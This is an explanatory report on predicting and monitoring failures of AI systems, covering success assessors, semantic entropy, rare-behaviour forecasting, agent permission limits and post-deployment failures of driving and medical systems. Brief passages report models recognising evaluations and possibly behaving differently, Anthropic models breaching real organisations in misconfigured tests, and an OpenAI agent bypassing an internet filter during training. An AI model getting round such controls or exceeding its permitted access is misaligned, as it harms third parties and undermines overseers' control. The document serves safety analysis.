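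Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, paired 41 language models with 12 simple assessors each, making 492 pairs. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions, and tested them on another part. Most pairs performed close to chance, and the best separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC near 0.7.

The benchmark also measures the predictably valid region, the share of questions a system can accept while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. The most accurate language model answered 75% of questions correctly. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs could accept a good share of questions, but the region was much smaller at 10% and close to zero for every assessor at limits below 5%. The results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of questions that the assessors had not trained on.

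Pacchiardi and colleagues examined the mistakes of one of the best pairs, which combined an assessor with a version of GPT-4o. The questions that GPT-4o got wrong after the assessor had most confidently predicted success were short, and many looked straightforward. The assessor was most surprised by right answers to very long questions, often about law or engineering. The researchers blame the language model for these failures, not the assessor, but a user needs an assessor precisely to identify questions that seem easy but are not.

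**Rating what a task demands.** Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues give the assessor better information than a question's wording. In their method, ADeLe, a language model rates each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess. The assessor, a collection of decision trees, predicts success from these 19 numbers.

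They tested it on 15 language models with 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The table compares its average AUROC with those of two alternatives, an assessor based on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and a language model fine-tuned to predict success. The averages give more weight to more accurate language models.

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
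|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings lose the least AUROC on new benchmarks on average, but the loss varies between models. AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, an early reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an assessor that catches 80% of o1's errors also rejects about 26% of its right answers on familiar tasks and about 52% on new benchmarks.

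The researchers attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the data. Their questions don't cover enough combinations of demands, and too few are hard enough to make the best models fail. These figures come from the preprint, and AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* gives the reference for the version published in *Nature* in 2026.

Ratings like these could give a language model something close to an ODD. A developer might use a program to accept only questions that need no more than level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 3 in scientific knowledge. The limits would have to be well below the model's measured ability, because ADeLe defines ability as the level at which the model gets half the questions right. Filtering questions this way would also depend on how accurately a language model rates them.

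### Answers that vary and answers that don't

An assessor needs a record of earlier successes and failures. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead ask the model the same question several times. Language models usually choose at random among likely continuations, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may give a different answer each time.

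The method collects ten answers and groups them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program trained for this purpose. In the simplest version, semantic entropy is the entropy used earlier for ensembles, −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is now the share of answers in group c. One of the paper's examples is a question about which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes says G12D.

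| Ten answers | Entropy of the exact wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All say G12C, in ten different wordings | 2.30 | 0 |
| Six say G12C and four say G12D, in ten different wordings | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| All say G12D, in ten different wordings | 2.30 | 0 |

Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model. An entropy measure that ignored meaning scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the model's internal features. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, but it takes about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. It can also group answers incorrectly. For a question about when a television service began, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and raised a false alarm.

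The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, and semantic entropy will then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such systematic errors.

Agents make consistent errors too. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports on four models that attempted 200 questions several times each. On the hard questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases and were consistently wrong in 52 of them. The paper defines a question as hard if the models' average accuracy on it was below 40%, so the high share of wrong answers partly follows from the definition. Across all the questions, consistent behaviour went with higher accuracy for three of the four models, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty.

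As models improve, consistent errors may make up a larger share of their mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that reasoning models make fewer mistakes but tend to repeat the same one. In its tests, taking the most common of eight answers instead of a single answer raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for ordinary models and by 1.1 for reasoning models. That difference alone is weak evidence, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed roughly a quarter of the errors in both groups. The paper describes the voting results only as consistent with its argument. But if the argument is right, sampling again will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

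### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer also needs to know about harmful outputs that are too rare to appear in a test. After 1,000 queries without one, the rule of three still allows a rate of 3 in 1,000, which could mean 300 harmful outputs in 100,000 queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring how close the model came to producing the output:

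1. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's output will show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one particular text, a program can multiply the probabilities the model gives to its successive pieces. It can then measure a chance of one in a million without generating a million answers. If many texts would count, the researchers generate at least 100 answers and count how many do.
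2. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. They fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts such a line for the upper tail of many distributions.
4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

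In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. For simplicity, the line here goes through only two measured points:

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the developer had generated one answer to each test query, the chance of seeing a harmful output would have been below 1 in 5,000. In a deployment with 100,000 queries, the riskiest query has about a 1 in 60 chance of producing a harmful output, and the chance of at least one across all the queries is about 10%.

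Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. These large errors were mostly in forecasts of very small probabilities.

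The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller test that counted harmful instructions in any wording, it correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

Each forecast uses only the ten highest scores, so it is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. The researchers checked forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, while widely used models receive billions of queries a day. Above all, the researchers assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption would fail if attackers changed their requests after each refusal or if users found new uses for a model.

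A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each, so the probabilities measured in a test may not apply in deployment, even if the queries cover the same subjects. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites earlier tests in which frontier models distinguished evaluation transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of up to 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percentage point between the two settings. Even a smaller difference could matter for a forecast of rare behaviour, though, because the probabilities involved are often far below 1%.

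### Narrowing the domain by design

A company that builds a product on a language model can choose a much smaller domain than the model's developer did. Suppose an airline uses an agent only for refunds. The agent can look up a booking and request a refund, but has no tool for sending email or changing flights. An ordinary program checks every request and rejects any refund that exceeds what the passenger paid or would bring the day's total above €20,000.

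These limits apply to the agent's actions, not its inputs. The airline can't lose more than €20,000 a day through the agent's refunds, whatever a passenger types or the model generates. Engineers can prove this from a few lines of code without analysing the network, much as a perception contract lets them prove that an aircraft is safe without analysing pixels. The proof holds even when the model is confidently wrong, because the program doesn't use the model's confidence.

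The agent can still make mistakes within the limits, such as paying the wrong passenger. In the tests in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, incorrect financial figures were the most common kind of rule violation. A program can catch many of these errors by recalculating the refund from the fare rules, but it can't as easily check whether a passenger's account of a family emergency meets the airline's conditions.

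A restriction on topics is harder to enforce, because the filter that recognises an off-topic request is usually another model. But a narrow range of topics makes testing much more useful. The airline can draw a random sample of real refund requests and have staff work out the right decision for each. If the agent makes no errors on the sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its error rate, provided that future requests are similar. The ADeLe results suggest that an assessor trained on past refund requests should also do better than one facing unfamiliar tasks.

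Permissions can limit the harm from errors that remain. The airline could let the agent read bookings but not alter them, or require staff to approve large refunds. Approval helps most when a decision is easier to check than to make, as with the anagrams. If staff have to repeat the whole investigation to check a decision, they may simply accept the agent's answer, as many participants did in the study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues.

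Engineers also have to consider what an agent can do with several tools together. A tool that reads passengers' records and a tool that sends email may each seem harmless, but together they let the agent leak private data. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs to review, and larger combinations can cause harm even if every pair is safe. The software that enforces the agent's limits also needs testing, because an agent may find a way around them, as one did in a 2026 incident covered in the next section.

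## Failures found only after deployment

Developers can state a model's domain of validity, test the model within it and add monitors, and still discover some failures only after deployment. Five cases are documented well enough to show what the developers had stated beforehand, what a monitor could have detected and how long the failure took to discover.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, provides terms for these cases. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm done by a system in which nothing has broken. The design may have no provision for a situation, or a sensor or algorithm may perform too poorly in it. The standard divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system is safe in them. For the landing system, the four groups might include:

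| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clear daytime approach that the developers have tested | A night approach on which the network finds no runway |
| Unknown | A harmless pattern of shadows that nobody has tested | A loosened camera mount that nobody has thought of |

Developers can redesign the system to handle a known unsafe scenario, or exclude the scenario from the operational design domain (ODD). They can do neither for a scenario they haven't found, so the standard calls for searching for unknown unsafe scenarios before release and monitoring for them afterwards. It allows some to remain if developers can show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

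### A condition nobody listed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber allowed the system to drive only on routes it had mapped, at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened on a dry, lit road, within all these limits, so a monitor that checked them would not have rejected the drive. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

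The design had no provision for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk. The software predicted an object's path partly from a typical goal for its class, and crossing in the middle of a block was not a goal it could assign to a pedestrian. It could still infer such a path from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. In this case it never did:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
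|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed the object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and restarted its prediction. A monitor could have flagged the repeated changes and slowed the car without recognising a pedestrian. The car had enough room to stop, since the radar first detected the woman at about 107 metres and the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake imply a stopping distance of about 41 metres.

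Such a monitor would also have slowed the car for harmless objects, and Uber was already worried about false alarms. By the time the software detected an emergency, avoiding the collision required harder braking than the design allowed. The software suppressed braking for one second in case the alarm was false, then planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

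The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they had encountered some on test drives, but the software made no provision for them. The company's crash records contained no warning, since none of the 37 crashes and incidents from the previous 18 months involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, and the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

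### A listed condition handled wrongly

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses, but some drove on too early. Waymo reported the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car moved off.

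The feature existed before the fault, so Waymo's earlier driving contained no examples of the fault. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's field monitoring picked up that event, but engineers identified the fault only in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. They installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

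NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a single media report about a car in Atlanta prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already occurred.

A simple rule rejecting any plan to move while the bus's stop arm is out could have caught the August fault. Unlike Uber's software, Waymo's had recognised the important object and was already yielding to it. The rule would still have depended on the car's cameras and software to recognise the stop arm.

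The fix did not end the incidents. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the city's school district, Austin ISD, reports 19 violations. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

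That can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too. The proposed rule would also have failed here if the software could not tell whether the signals were active. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

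On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix may still have made incidents rarer, since the period after it was nearly a year long and the fault had been in use for only about three months. NHTSA has yet to identify the causes of the incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

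When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that figure is right, it is weak evidence of how the cars behave around school buses, because encounters with them make up a tiny share of all driving. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that photograph vehicles passing illegally, and such cameras record errors independently of Waymo's software.

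### A sepsis model and a quality check

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, which supplies hospital record systems, used data from three health systems to develop a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Flagging the same number at random would have missed 82%, so the model did better than chance, but its performance was far below what its published figures suggested. About one alert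 in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

Some of the gap may come from differences in how studies define sepsis, but the hospital's daily use of the model would not have revealed the gap. A patient with a wrongly low score gets no alert, and staff who later diagnose sepsis have little reason to look up the score. Finding the problem took a separate study that compared the scores with diagnoses. The study covered hospital stays starting in December 2018, and its results appeared in June 2021.

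*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes a safety check that caused problems in Thailand. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and a Google system checked the photographs for signs of retinal damage. The system rejected photographs that it could not grade reliably, as a cautious monitor should. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%.

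Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and photographs came out dim. When the system rejected a photograph, the protocol sent the patient to a specialist, who might be far away, even if a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. A rejection left the patient without a result from the system and could mean extra travel and waiting. Beede and colleagues found the problem by watching nurses work and interviewing them. The research team then changed the protocol so that specialists would review rejected photographs before anyone had to travel.

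### A false assumption about the environment

Developers also make assumptions about the environment a model runs in. In cybersecurity tests, for example, they assume that the model can reach only practice targets. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

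A detector for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have helped, because the task in such tests is to break into systems. The developers needed to check the test environment instead. They could block outside connections by default, try to make one before each test, and log all outgoing traffic. The earliest incidents happened in April, at least three months before the public learned of them.

Even a barrier that developers set up deliberately can fail. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on internet addresses during training and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the training run.

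### Estimating how much remains unseen

Operators can use a log of unusual events to roughly estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type. Suppose the operators of a landing system have logged 2,000 such events and sorted them into types, such as glare from a wet runway, and 60 of the events are the only ones of their type. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance of a new type at about 60/2,000, or 3%.

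To see why, suppose the events are independent and their order carries no information. Each of the 2,000 events was then equally likely to have come last. If the last event was one of the 60, its type was new, because no other event shares it. Otherwise, its type was already in the log. The chance that the last event was of a new type is therefore 60 in 2,000.

The algebra gives the same result. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all events, the chance that the next event after n others is new is, on average,

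Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

because type i must be absent from the first n events and then occur. The expected number of types seen exactly once in n events is

E[N₁] = Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the average chance that an event is new after n − 1 others. In a long log, one more event barely changes this chance, so N₁/n is a good estimate of the chance that the next event is new. The estimate doesn't require a list of the missing types or a guess at their number. Its standard error is about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 20, the standard error of the 3% estimate is about 0.5 percentage points.

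The estimate depends on how finely people sort the events. If a reviewer decides that the two events in each of those 20 pairs are of different types, the number of types seen once rises from 60 to 100 and the estimate rises from 3% to 5%. The estimate measures how often new types occur, not how much harm they do.

The independence assumption fails if one storm produces 30 related events, and the estimate applies only while conditions stay the same. Waymo's August release created a new kind of failure, so no calculation on earlier logs could have accounted for it. The estimate would not have helped at Uber for a different reason: the operators had already encountered jaywalkers, but that experience had not led to changes in the software.

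Silent errors are a more serious omission. The formula estimates the chance that the next *logged* event will be new, and an event is logged only if a person or monitor notices it. If a model gives a low score to a patient who has sepsis, there is no alert and no log entry. Confident errors that pass every monitor are missing from both the 60 and the 2,000, so a log with few new types may mean that the system is well understood or that its worst mistakes go unnoticed.

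### What teams watch

Teams mostly monitor deployed models through indirect signs of failure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and articles, distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the right answers. Because the right answers are often unavailable during operation, teams use drift in the inputs or predictions as a stand-in for a fall in accuracy.

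A drift test compares recent inputs with a reference sample. One common measure, the population stability index, divides a property into bins and computes

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares of bin i. Suppose 20% of a landing system's reference images are dark, 60% medium and 20% bright, and the shares in winter are 40%, 50% and 10%. The index is then 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change, but the threshold has no fixed connection with accuracy. The network may cope well with dark images, or it may fail on a rare kind of image that hardly affects the index.

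Statistical significance is also a poor guide to whether a difference matters. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. At the usual 5% level, that gap must reach about 19 percentage points to raise an alarm when each sample has 100 images, but only 0.2 points when each has a million. A system that processes many images can therefore raise constant alarms over differences that don't matter.

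Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, asked 37 practitioners in seven group sessions what their teams record. The table shows in how many sessions some of the measures came up:

| What teams record | Sessions out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Predictions, such as the share of positive ones | 6 |
| Inputs to the model, such as the share of missing values | 5 |
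| Actions taken, such as how often the system intervenes | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as sales | 4 |
| Written limits on input values, such as an age between 18 and 100 | 2 |

The participants came from six organisations, mainly banks and technology or online retail companies, so the counts may not apply to hospitals or airlines. The counts still suggest that teams record a model's inputs and outputs more often than whether the outputs were right. Written limits, the closest of these five to an ODD, came up least often.

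Outcomes are harder to use because they arrive late. If a hospital scores 200 patients a day and takes 30 days to confirm each diagnosis, it will have scored 6,000 patients before it can check the first score. Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was correct. Leest and colleagues found that teams often can't observe what would have happened without an intervention. If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alert may have been a false alarm or the antibiotics may have worked.

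Drift tests would have helped little in most of the five cases. Jaywalkers had been on Tempe's streets all along, and Waymo's fault came from a change in the software rather than on the roads. Comparing Michigan's patients with Epic's training data might have given a warning, but a hospital can't do that unless the vendor shares the data. In Thailand, the team didn't need a test because they could see from the system's rejection rate that something was wrong.

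### Staged release and shadow operation

In a staged release, developers install new software on a small part of the fleet and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a fault, but rare faults can get through. Waymo received its 12 citations within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is one per 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had received the August release first, those cars would have driven 100,000 miles a week and taken 12 weeks, on average, to receive one citation. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate would take 36 weeks without a citation.

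Shadow operation can produce evidence faster. The new software runs on live inputs while the old software stays in control, and engineers examine the cases where the two disagree. In the August release, the new version would sometimes have planned to move while the old one kept waiting beside a school bus. Engineers could have found such cases before any car drove on, if they had picked out the disagreements near school buses from thousands of trivial ones.

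Shadow operation also suits hospitals, which can compute scores without showing them to staff and compare them with later diagnoses. Michigan had 2,552 sepsis cases, far more than it would have needed to notice that a model was missing two-thirds of them. But shadow operation can't show what would have happened if the new software had acted, and it won't reveal an error that both versions make. Uber's operators would not have learned about the missing provision by comparing two versions that both lacked it.

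After a failure, developers can restrict the domain while they work on a repair. Waymo had no final remedy ready when it recalled software that could let its cars drive into standing water on faster roads. In the meantime, it tightened the weather limits on operation and updated its maps. All affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA.

### Duties after release

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Article 13 separately requires instructions for use.

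A reporting deadline that starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident does not help catch errors that nobody notices. The duty to collect data could help catch them if the plan includes checking a sample of outputs against correct answers. A provider that only counted complaints could have monitored the sepsis model for years without learning that it missed most cases.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make to a model, how they will develop and test each one, and the risks and benefits of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time. The school bus fault shows why the tests should cover more than the part being changed. Waymo changed how its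 software predicts the behaviour of other road users, and the failure appeared in a feature that the change had left alone. Tests of only the changed part could easily have missed it.

### Which failures could have been foreseen or caught

The table shows whether developers could have foreseen each failure before deployment or caught it during operation.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
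| Uber | Foreseeable and catchable | Operators were already preparing for jaywalkers, and the changing classifications were a warning |
| Waymo's August fault | Catchable, and perhaps foreseeable | The software was already yielding to the bus, so a rule could have kept the car still; shadow operation might have exposed the conflict earlier |
| Sepsis model's low accuracy | Foreseeable | A test on the hospital's own past records would have measured it |
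| Retinal quality check | Foreseeable | A hundred trial photographs from the clinics would almost certainly have included ten or more rejections |
| Anthropic's tests | Foreseeable and probably catchable | An attempted outside connection would have exposed the misconfiguration, and blocking such connections could have stopped the attacks |

No case belongs entirely under "neither", partly because all the cases chosen were ones investigators had already traced to a cause. A cause looks easier to foresee than it was after someone has documented it. Uber's engineers could have listed hundreds of other hazards that never led to a crash.

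For some failures in these cases, only the rate was predictable. The hospital could have predicted that the model would miss about two-thirds of sepsis patients, but not which ones. The missed patients had low scores, as did thousands of patients without sepsis, so a monitor that used only the score would have accepted the model's output for all of them. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin is harder to classify. Waymo could have foreseen that assistants would sometimes be wrong and measured how often, but the car had requested help because its own software had not resolved the question. Nobody can classify the other incidents after the fix until NHTSA establishes what caused them.
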